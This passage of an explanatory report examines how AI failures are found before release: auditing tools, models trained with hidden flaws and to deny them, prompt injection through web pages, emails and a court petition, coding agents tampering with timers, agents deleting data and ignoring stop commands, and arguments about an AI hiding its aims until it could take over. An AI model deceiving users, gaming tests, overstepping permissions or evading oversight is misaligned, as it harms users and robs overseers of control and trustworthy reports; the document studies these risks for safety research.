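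Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 instructions, including ones about several AI agents conspiring. Among the models tested, Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. It repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misdescribed them when questioned. Newer models generally did better than older ones, and both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 rarely deceived users or helped with misuse.

Petri is useful for comparing models on the same scenarios or showing that a fault exists, but developers can't use its scores to estimate how often a fault will occur in real use. Researchers choose scenarios that are likely to provoke bad behaviour, so the measured rate depends largely on which scenarios they choose.

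The auditor can improvise within a scenario, but someone still has to think of roughly the right scenario. According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, including Haiku 4.5, which later sent a useless tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. To test for that behavior before release, someone would have needed to write an instruction like "check what the model does when it invents tasks for itself on random websites", which would have been an odd thing to write at the time.

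Recent models also often identify their situation as a possible test, and OpenAI reports that this has affected the results of some tests. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use.

### Planting flaws to test the auditors

If an audit finds no flaws, the model may have none or the audit may have missed them. Researchers can test an audit method by deliberately training a flaw into a model and checking whether auditors who haven't been told what it is can identify it.

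Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, did this on a large scale. They started with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and chose 14 flaws. Some were obvious, such as constant flattery. Others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appeared only in particular situations. Some copies of the model learned their flaw from example conversations, and others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each copy not to admit its flaw. All the combinations made 56 models.

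The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each flawed model and then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools. These are some of the results:

| What the auditor could use | Flaw identified |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and summaries of Petri's audits | 30.9% |
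| Conversation and a tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation and many samples of the model continuing a piece of text | 58.0% |

The auditor usually failed to identify the flaw through ordinary conversation alone, even with ten guesses. The best tool had another model write the beginnings of many varied texts, which the flawed model then continued outside the usual chat format. This succeeded over 80% of the time on models that had learned their flaw from documents, but much less often on models that had learned it from example conversations.

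The tools' average success rate was only 22.2% for the hardest models, which had learned from examples and then had the stronger training against admitting their flaw. No tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points for these models. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of training best resembles the way real flaws arise, so relying on the higher figures would be unwise.

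#### Why extra tools sometimes made audits worse

Petri's summaries helped the auditor find some flaws and made others harder to find. In 64 attempts to identify models that deferred to mistaken users, the auditor succeeded 41 times with the summaries, up from 17 without them. But its successes with models that withheld information to protect animals fell from 60 to 37. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern dramatic misconduct such as sabotage, and the auditor spent its time following up suspicions of such misconduct instead of exploring for itself. The honesty tool caused a similar problem, because models using it often confessed to faults they did not have.

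In other cases, the auditor had the evidence but misread it. One model grew more cheerful as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the auditor took it for sycophancy.

A tool can also expose a flaw that ordinary questions rarely reveal, as it did with a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The tool prompted the model to write the user's side of a conversation, and the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then posed as staff of different AI companies and noticed the favouritism. With this tool, the auditor identified the flaw in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

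#### How much a clean audit should reassure a developer

These success rates make it possible to estimate what a clean audit is worth. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw (an invented figure), and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit would find such a flaw with probability *s*, the chance that the model is flawed despite a clean result is

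0.2 × (1 − s) / (0.2 × (1 − s) + 0.8).

If an audit finds no flaw, the chance that the model has one falls from 20% to about 14% when the audit uses ordinary conversation, which has a 35.5% success rate. The chance falls to 9.5% with the best tool's 58% success rate, and to about 16% with the 22.2% rate for the hardest models. Repeating the audit would help less than one might expect, because the auditor tends to miss the same flaws each time.

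Real audits could be less successful than these. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training leaves clear traces in a model, and the auditor knew there was a flaw to find. Real audits could also be more successful, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model and a stronger one might use the tools better. Human experts have had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, and another in which auditors who could only converse with the models failed to tell which were deliberately underperforming.

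### Giving selected organisations early access

Sometimes a developer knows what a new model could do but can't prevent the harm alone. If the model is good at finding security flaws in other companies' software, those companies have to repair the flaws. Staged access gives them a chance to do this before attackers can use a similar model.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model of this kind, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public. Willison reported that Anthropic thought the model's hacking abilities were strong enough that the software industry needed time to prepare. The company gave the model to selected organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI* lists Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners.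 Many people use software from these organisations, so a repair by one partner could protect far more people than its own staff.

These partners, unlike the early users of Bing's chat mode, could repair the software an attacker would target, and Anthropic asked them to use the model to do so.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity security flaws by 22 May. In June the company invited about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The first partners therefore had a head start of about nine weeks, and those invited in June had about one week.

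A flaw stays dangerous until someone repairs it and users install the repair, so the number of flaws found overstates how well users are protected. Anthropic wrote that the slow part of the work used to be finding flaws and was now checking, disclosing and patching them. A longer head start would have allowed more repairs, but Anthropic could not control how soon another developer would release a comparable model.

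## How often earlier research and warnings had described the failure

Most methods for finding failures before release need someone to decide what to look for. Published research is an obvious source of ideas, since researchers had described several well-known failures years before the public encountered them. For each failure, we can ask whether earlier work described it, whether the developer knew, and whether they changed the product in time.

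Almost any failure can look predicted in hindsight, because people have long warned that computers make mistakes. It is fairer to count research or a warning only if it appeared before the failure and explained the fault clearly enough for a tester to write a test for it.

### Five failures and the research before them

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed, eight years before Tay, that outsiders can corrupt a system that learns from what they send it. Nelson and colleagues studied a filter that learns from its user's email which words suggest spam. An attacker who supplied 1% of the training messages could make the filter block so much legitimate mail that it became useless. The researchers also proposed checking whether learning from a message would make the filter less accurate, and discarding the message if so.

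This research only partly matches Tay's failure. A tester who knew it would have asked what strangers could teach the chatbot. But a filter's mistakes are easy to count, and nobody had an equally simple way to measure damage to a chatbot. The research also did not apply to Tay's repeat function, which let people dictate posts without teaching Tay anything. There is no public evidence of whether Tay's developers knew about the research.

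False statements by text generators are a closer match. *Faithful to the Original* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2018) found made-up facts in nearly 30% of the outputs of a leading summarising program. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), people checked one-sentence summaries of news articles, and more than 70% contained something the article did not support. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested language models on 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and larger models tended to do worse.

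OpenAI, where Hilton worked, knew about the problem. When it announced ChatGPT in November 2022, it warned that the chatbot sometimes gave plausible but incorrect answers. But in 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and told the court he had not realised it could do that. The judge sanctioned two lawyers in the case. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, calls the fake citation the best-known of AI's legal mistakes.

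The same research fits the case of Cursor, a programming tool, better than that of Air Canada's chatbot, which may only have repeated prewritten answers. In April 2025, Cursor's AI support agent told customers about a nonexistent policy limiting them to one device per subscription. The company apologised and began labelling support emails written by AI. This happened 14 months after the Air Canada ruling, so it also repeated a widely reported failure.

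Earlier research on sycophancy had described both the fault in GPT-4o and its likely cause. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) gave models a short biography of a user followed by a question on which people disagree. On questions about philosophy and language-processing research, the largest models chose the answer that suited the user more than 90% of the time. Training on human feedback did not remove the tendency. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five commercial and open assistants, including OpenAI's GPT-4. They also found that people choosing between two answers were more likely to prefer one that matched the user's views.

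Results on sycophancy in one of OpenAI's models had been published 18 months before the April 2025 update, but the company still had no sycophancy test in its launch process. The earlier sycophancy papers mostly measured agreement with users on facts and opinions, and contained little about mental health. But in 2023 the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in a journal editorial that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis.

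Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not What You've Signed Up For*, showed that an AI assistant can obey instructions hidden in a web page it reads for its user. They demonstrated this on Bing's chat mode and published about two weeks after the chat mode launched, so Microsoft learned of the weakness in public. In June 2025 researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft repaired that flaw, and Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, found no documented harm to customers. According to Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, somebody reportedly hid instructions in a petition to a Brazilian labour court in May 2026 to manipulate an AI system called Galileu.

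Of the five failures, cheating by coding agents has the longest history. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses reward hacking. In one of its examples, a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess stops looking. The paper contains no experiments on this, but OpenAI soon published a real case. A program it had trained to play a boat-racing game for points drove the boat in circles, hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. The program scored about 20% more than human players.

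In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research programming tasks. When asked to make a program faster, for example, it tampered with the timer. Anthropic had described similar behavior in Claude 3.7 Sonnet at that model's release in February 2025, and later said that its next models were 65% less likely to take such shortcuts. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who helped describe the problem in 2016, had by then co-founded Anthropic. Although the company knew about the problem, in 2026 it was still repairing training tasks that rewarded cheating.

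| Failure | Could earlier work have suggested a test? | Did the developer know of the fault? | What the developer had done before the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay's abusive posts, 2016 | Partly | Unclear | Built filters that did not stop this attack |
| Court decisions invented by ChatGPT, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Warned users |
| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Discouraged it in written guidelines, without a launch test |
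| Assistants targeted with hidden instructions, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Added defences that attackers could still get around |
| Cheating by coding agents, 2025 | In general terms | Yes | Studied it and reduced it in some models |

### Different gaps and their remedies

GPT-4o's flattery is the clearest case of a failure that researchers had studied but OpenAI had left out of its release tests. More research would have added little. OpenAI needed someone to turn published findings into tests, and it needed a rule that a bad result could delay the launch. Doing both would have taken less work than discovering a new kind of failure.

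Tests can also miss whole categories of failure. Kumar and colleagues collected 487 public records of failures and security flaws involving AI agents, and compared them with InjecAgent, a published test of 1,054 cases. Every InjecAgent case involves an attacker who plants instructions, but 92 of the records describe failures without an attacker, such as Replit's agent deleting a customer's database. Kumar and colleagues compared only one test, and others do cover ordinary mistakes. They also work for a company that sells security products for agents.

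Developers have tested for invented citations and hidden instructions and still have no reliable fix for either, so another release test would mostly confirm what they know. Even legal research tools that look up real documents before answering gave false information at rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Until a fix exists, developers can limit the damage. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends that the model only propose actions and that separate software decide which to allow. This limit works even when the model follows the wrong instructions.

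Some failures seem to have been new, though it is hard to prove that nobody had described them before. In one, GPT-5.1 habitually used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about a murder while inventing tasks for itself. The calculator habit could be classed as reward hacking, but reading *Concrete Problems* would not have led anyone to test for it. Developers cannot find faults like these by reading more papers. They need open-ended searches, such as the audit of replayed conversations that found the calculator habit, and small trials in which somebody reads the complaints.

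Researchers and developers can also neglect the same risks. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues compared the risks that developers mention in the documents accompanying their models, the risks that researchers have catalogued, and the harms recorded in the AI Incident Database. Developers concentrated on technical problems such as bias, and researchers on effects on society. Both paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common among the recorded harms, although OpenAI had worried about them in 2019.

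### Warnings that were premature or wrong

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce misleading news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The staged release may have helped a little, but there was no widespread misuse after the full release either.

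OpenAI was right about the dangers it named but premature in expecting them from GPT-2, which was too weak to cause them. Of the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, Atherton classed 27 as scams and impersonation and 25 as political influence operations. Many of these involved cloned voices or fake videos, which GPT-2 could not make.

Other research has described faults that appear in experiments but have caused little known harm. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. An image-recognition program misread the sign in about 85% of the video frames. Nobody seems to have traced a real crash to such stickers, and the accidents that made the news involved more ordinary things, such as parked firetrucks.

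Many people also expected AI fakes to disrupt the 2024 elections. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. They judged that people could have made content similar to the deceptive cases cheaply without AI.

False alarms matter because a developer has to choose among warnings before knowing which are right. Suppose researchers had described each of 20 public failures in advance, but had also published 380 equally serious warnings about failures that never happened. Only 5% of their warnings would have come true, even though they had predicted every failure. Developers might have prevented some of the other 380 failures by acting on the warnings, so the 5% would be hard to interpret.

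Nobody has counts like these for AI. The five pairs above are well known partly because the research closely matched the failure, so they can't show how often research describes failures beforehand.

### Whether recorded incidents prevent repeats

A real incident is a much better warning than a hypothetical one, at least for other companies. McGregor (2020) introduced the AI Incident Database for this reason in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, arguing that companies kept making the same mistakes because they had no shared record of them. A product manager planning video recommendations for children, for example, could search the database and learn that YouTube Kids had recommended unsuitable videos.

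McGregor modeled the AI Incident Database on aviation, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because the industry records and studies its accidents. But aviation has expert investigators, whereas the database depends mainly on news reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 of the database's incidents and concluded that it falls short of its original purpose, because journalists rarely report the technical details a developer would need. The database's editors have tried to collect accounts from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of the incidents added since that effort began have one.

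Richards and colleagues mention an exception in which better information helped. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, official investigators published detailed reports. A researcher used these and other accounts to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones.

The AI Incident Database is growing quickly. In March 2026 it held 1,366 distinct incidents, drawn from 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). By mid-November its highest incident number was 1828, although these numbers are not an exact count of incidents. The OECD's monitor, which also includes hazards, lists about 18,100 events.

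These totals depend partly on where editors look, so they don't measure how often AI fails. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton, the database's lead editor, had noticed reports of fake videos around an election there and searched for earlier ones. Other places presumably have similar incidents that no editor has looked for. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) therefore suggests treating such totals as a lower bound for most kinds of harm.

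No study seems to have measured whether companies that use the database repeat fewer mistakes, and doing so would be difficult. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) explains that the database labels an event a "variant" if it resembles an earlier one. But newspapers lose interest in familiar failures, so the records probably miss many repeats.

#### Invented court citations after 2023

Invented citations are the best-documented example of a repeated failure, because judges write about them. After *Mata v. Avianca*, the programmer Simon Willison suspected that the publicity would keep many lawyers from making the same mistake, but two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called this assumption naive. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that the researcher Damien Charlotin's database had about 712 court decisions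 on invented material by the end of 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year. Hicks reports that it had more than 2,000 by November 2026.

Pfefferkorn writes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that AI-generated errors have kept appearing in court filings despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. In April 2026, even Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm, reportedly filed a bankruptcy motion containing such errors.

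Publicity may have made each user more careful even though the number of cases grew, because far more people now use AI for legal work. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who may never have heard of *Mata*. The total also leaves out invented citations that courts didn't notice, because Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. But the repeated cases do show that warning users is a weak repair, because each new user has to learn about the problem, while a change to the product would protect them all.

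#### Repeats among AI agents

Developers and testers also repeat failures they could have read about. Seven months after Replit's agent deleted a database against instructions, an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, and ignored commands to stop. Yue's job was to make AI systems do what people want, so she probably knew this kind of failure was possible.

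In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. In late October, AI agents in tests run by the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated staff. The tests had different aims, but in both cases the agents affected an outside organisation that had not agreed to take part.

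One way to make old incidents more useful is to bring them to a developer's attention automatically. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026), in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, describe such a method, developed by Trustible, a sponsor of the database:

1. For each past incident, a language model writes a short statement of what the system was for, as someone might have written it before launch.
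2. It writes a similar statement for each system that a company uses or plans to use.
3. A program compares the statements by meaning and shows the company the closest incidents.

An airline planning a chatbot to answer refund questions would then probably find the Air Canada case, even if it uses a different supplier. Searching by supplier would miss that case and return many irrelevant ones. Kornilova and colleagues caution that finding no match doesn't mean there is no risk. They give no figures on whether the method has prevented any failures.

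### Recording near misses

Developers who learn only from failures that cause harm ignore most of the evidence. Suppose a chatbot invents a refund rule 100 times and only one customer loses money. A company that records every invented rule it notices could have dozens of examples before anyone makes a claim.

Security researchers already find some flaws before they cause harm. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 285 records come from researchers who demonstrated a flaw or reported it to the company responsible, and only five of these involved actual harm. There were also 92 failures without an attacker, and 87 of them involved harm. These proportions depend on what people choose to publish, so they don't measure how dangerous agents are. But they suggest that the public hears about most attacks on agents before they cause harm, and about most of agents' own mistakes only afterward.

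Mature high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). Laws only partly fill the gap. The EU defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has occurred. California's definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even when nobody is hurt, if the deception greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. An invented refund rule falls far below either threshold.

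Automatic monitoring can't catch every failure. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents. Customers and staff need an easy way to report odd behaviour, and somebody has to read the reports, which did not happen effectively when a user in India complained about Bing's "Sydney".

The number of incident reports can itself be a problem. The Loss of Control Observatory recorded more than 300 reports in July 2026 of AI systems lying, ignoring instructions or escaping users' control, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to an Axios report cited in Parekh's *AI* (2026). Sidhu and colleagues stress that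 collecting incidents reduces risk only if somebody analyses them. Minor faults may also have different causes from the rare disasters people most want to prevent.

Developers hold most of the detailed records, and outsiders cannot analyse reports that stay inside a company, as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). A company has little reason to publish its near misses if rivals, journalists and lawyers will use them against it. US aviation addresses a similar problem by having NASA, rather than the regulator, collect reports in confidence. The regulator generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations they report promptly. A similar system for AI could give developers the same kind of protection for faults that hurt nobody, while still allowing people who were harmed to sue.

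## When research has to start before the first failure

Small incidents and near misses are useful warnings if they come early enough for people to prepare for a serious failure. Long before chatbots existed, writers on technology disagreed about how far to rely on such warnings.

### Uncertain dangers and late changes

Wildavsky, an American political scientist, argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that taking risks often makes life safer. He used "anticipation" for attempts to avoid hazards that are only hypothesised, for example by forbidding the sale of certain drugs. "Resilience" is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear and to recover from them. A biomedical industry that can develop new drugs for new diseases is resilient in this sense.

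In the chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, Wildavsky prefers resilience because nobody can be sure which of many possible dangers will occur, so attempts to anticipate them may fail. When forecasts fail, people can still rely on resilience, but they acquire it only by coping with adversity. On this view, a society that prevented every small failure would be badly prepared for a large one that nobody had foreseen.

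Wildavsky thinks anticipation is better only if people know what will go wrong, when it will happen, how to prevent it and how much prevention they need, and then do it. An airline about to launch a chatbot that answers questions about refunds can know all this. It knows that chatbots invent rules and that the risk begins at launch. It can compare the chatbot's answers with its written policy, and a few hundred questions would probably reveal the common errors. The airline then only has to do the work. But before Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its tip to the Philadelphia police, nobody knew what would go wrong.

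The claim that people can always fall back on resilience is weak, because a large enough disaster can destroy the means of recovery. Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but his strict conditions for doing so concern how much people know and leave out how bad the harm would be. A poorly understood danger can still do too much harm for people to learn about it by letting it happen.

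David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He thought that a technology's social consequences "cannot be predicted early in the life of the technology", as quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time people discover the bad ones, the technology is hard to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that this is because people and institutions have already adjusted their behaviour to the technology, and those with an interest in keeping it obstruct control.

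OpenAI experienced a small version of this when protests from attached users led it to bring back GPT-4o.

Neither half of the dilemma holds strictly for AI. Researchers had described sycophancy and several other faults years before they became public failures, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can change it overnight. But Collingridge is still a useful corrective to Wildavsky, because waiting for evidence is reasonable only while change remains practical, and a developer may not notice when it no longer is.

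### The case for learning through use

OpenAI calls its policy of releasing a series of increasingly capable systems, and learning from each, "iterative deployment". OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gives the fullest argument for it, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, to arrive in a sudden jump. If so, earlier systems are mainly practice for that moment, and developers should treat them with more caution than their abilities seem to require. OpenAI did this when it withheld GPT-2.
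2. It now expects the first AGI to be one point in a long series of gradually more useful systems.
3. In a gradual series, each system resembles the next one, so its failures in real use show developers what to fix.
4. Theory and laboratory tests cannot predict all of these failures.
5. Gradual release also gives the public time to adapt, and lets people benefit sooner.

A later experience at the company supports the fourth step. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had not captured. They paused access, wrote new tests based on it, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. When staff replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more bad actions.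 OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

This is good evidence for starting with a small, closely watched group, but weaker evidence for a wide release, since OpenAI learned what it needed before giving the model to the public.

Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, argued that the burden of proof in the 2025 statement subtly tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Such evidence rarely exists for a failure that has never happened, so a developer following that rule would release almost every model, however serious the possible harm.

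OpenAI's statement is more cautious than that rule. The company writes that the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialised, and that it looks for safe ways to observe dangerous behaviour that nobody has seen in real use. It also calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive". If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might offer it only to trusted users, or release its outputs instead of the model itself. So OpenAI accepts that some research has to come first, but it remains unsettled what evidence would make it hold a model back.

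#### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, defend learning through use without relying on a developer's good judgement. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades, and expect the same gradual pace from AI. Their argument about safety has four main steps:

1. AI does harm when people use it, rather than when a developer invents a new method.
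2. Organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are costly. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because safety limited how quickly companies could expand each round of trials.
3. Before anyone trusts a system with important decisions, it has to work reliably on less important ones. A robot that breaks traffic laws or steals when someone sends it to buy paperclips "as quickly as possible" will be shut down and redesigned long before it controls a factory.
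4. Society therefore gets many opportunities to notice faults and limit the damage, often with defences outside the AI system, such as email filters and financial controls.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that people are bad at predicting what a technology will do to society. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) points out that the mental health crises linked to flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. The first example is a little unfair to researchers, some of whom had described both sycophancy and the risk to people prone to psychosis. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that predicting the particular effect and how to avoid it is much harder than foreseeing that chatbots might affect mental health.

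"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, but with more preparation than Wildavsky's version. It calls for early warning systems, funding for research on risks, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reporting of harmful events, all of which have to be set up before the harm occurs. It also describes catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developer's or user's intentions with disastrous results, as a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could help find out. It compares the risk to an asteroid that astronomers once gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the matter. This kind of uncertainty is a reason to do the research early as well as to avoid drastic restrictions.

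The third step is the most doubtful. Companies and individuals have already given AI agents access to live databases and email accounts without much proof that the agents are reliable, as the incidents at Replit and Meta showed. A system might also behave well in minor roles because people are watching it, and recent models often recognise tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and think developers have an advantage because they can inspect a model's internal workings. The experiments with planted flaws suggest that this advantage is still modest.

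*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. A slow start could equally be followed by rapid change. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their guide that their whole thesis could be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves repeatedly.

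In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan again defend resilience as the main answer to AI-assisted hacking and biological weapons. They estimate that restricting access to a dangerous capability gains a few months at most, because other developers and open-weight models soon catch up. They would use those months to strengthen defences. They don't expect the transition to be smooth by default, and name schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems at real risk. They also admit that governments have done little to build resilience so far, which is a serious problem because a plan to recover from failures can't replace prevention if nobody carries it out.

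### The case that trial and error will fail

Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, agrees that engineers usually succeed by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and improving it. He thinks humanity will probably survive if this works for advanced AI, so most of the danger lies in situations where it doesn't. He argues that people who want to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on those situations.

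This argument is about where extra research is most valuable. Wentworth describes several ways trial and error could fail, but the argument does not show that it probably will.

Developers may hide a problem while trying to remove it. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some faults but also stop the software from reporting others, so customers still suffer from faults the executive can't see. Wentworth thinks training AI on human feedback has the same effect, because it rewards the model for whatever looks good to the people rating it, including mistakes they overlook.

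Tests may also miss a danger because nobody thinks to check for it. For example, someone might ask an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that runs in a garage, test the design and share it online. The generator works, but it is also easy to convert into a bomb, which the tests didn't cover.

Some goals are also hard to measure. A campaigner can find out by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but can't as easily find out that way whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Wentworth takes this example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

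The flattery in GPT-4o partly fits Wentworth's account. OpenAI had rewarded the model for approval, and the approval ratings then looked fine. But users noticed the flattery within two days of the April update, so training on feedback had not hidden it from everyone. The version OpenAI restored flattered users more mildly, and its flattery attracted less attention and lasted much longer, which fits Wentworth's account better.

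One can also reply that trial and error usually works in part. Researchers can often find a way to practise on a problem that is hard to observe, as they did by planting flaws in models and checking whether auditors found them. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a 2025 response to Wentworth, discusses whether developers could start with an AI that mostly accepts correction and carefully improve it until it always does. Its author thinks that trying to build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) this way would be reckless and would probably fail.

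#### Before and after an AI can win

The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, sets out the central argument:

1. Developers have to align an AI, that is, give it goals compatible with human survival, before it is powerful enough to kill everyone or to resist being changed.
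2. They can safely test their methods only during that period, because a failed test later would leave nobody to learn from it.
3. An AI's situation is different once it could win. It then has a real option that it lacked in every earlier test.
4. Developers could try to fool a weaker AI into thinking it has this option. But the test would cover only an AI that is easy enough to fool.
5. Whether the methods still work therefore depends on a theory of how AI minds change as they become more powerful, and nobody can test that theory safely.

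Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing whether a colleague, Bob, would make a good dictator by appointing him mock dictator of a small town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still overpower him, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

They also imagine aliens who offer Earth great wealth for making a delivery to another star and threaten to destroy Earth if it fails. Physicists who knew only Newton's laws would have failed despite the laws' enormous record of successful predictions, because the laws break down at very high speeds. The only warnings would have been small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

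Critics can accept that testing differs from real use, since a difference matters only if it affects the result. In the discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, one participant points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Another argues that there will be many generations of AIs, each with more responsibility than the last, and that if AIs were becoming inclined to secretly pursue their own goals, some would try too early or do it badly. People would then see increasingly large failures well before an AI could take over.

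Others in the discussion reply that an AI capable of planning a takeover would see that revealing itself early was a poor strategy. Developers would correct the AIs that did so, but could still miss one that waited. They might also respond to each visible failure by making that behaviour rarer, without finding its cause.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can safely run the decisive test, but they have not shown how likely methods that pass all the safer tests are to fail it. A commenter on a later essay by Yudkowsky calls this a quantitative disagreement about how much of what developers learn from weaker AIs will carry over. The analogies with dictators and physicists can't provide that estimate. Researchers can at least measure how well safety methods carry over from one generation of models to the next, and they have to do so before developers need the answer.

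### Conditions for starting early

To learn from a failure, somebody has to notice it, stop the harm, find a remedy and apply it wherever the same fault exists. There also has to be something left to repair. Research has to start before the first failure when one of these conditions is likely to go unmet and the harm would be serious.

#### The first failure cannot be undone

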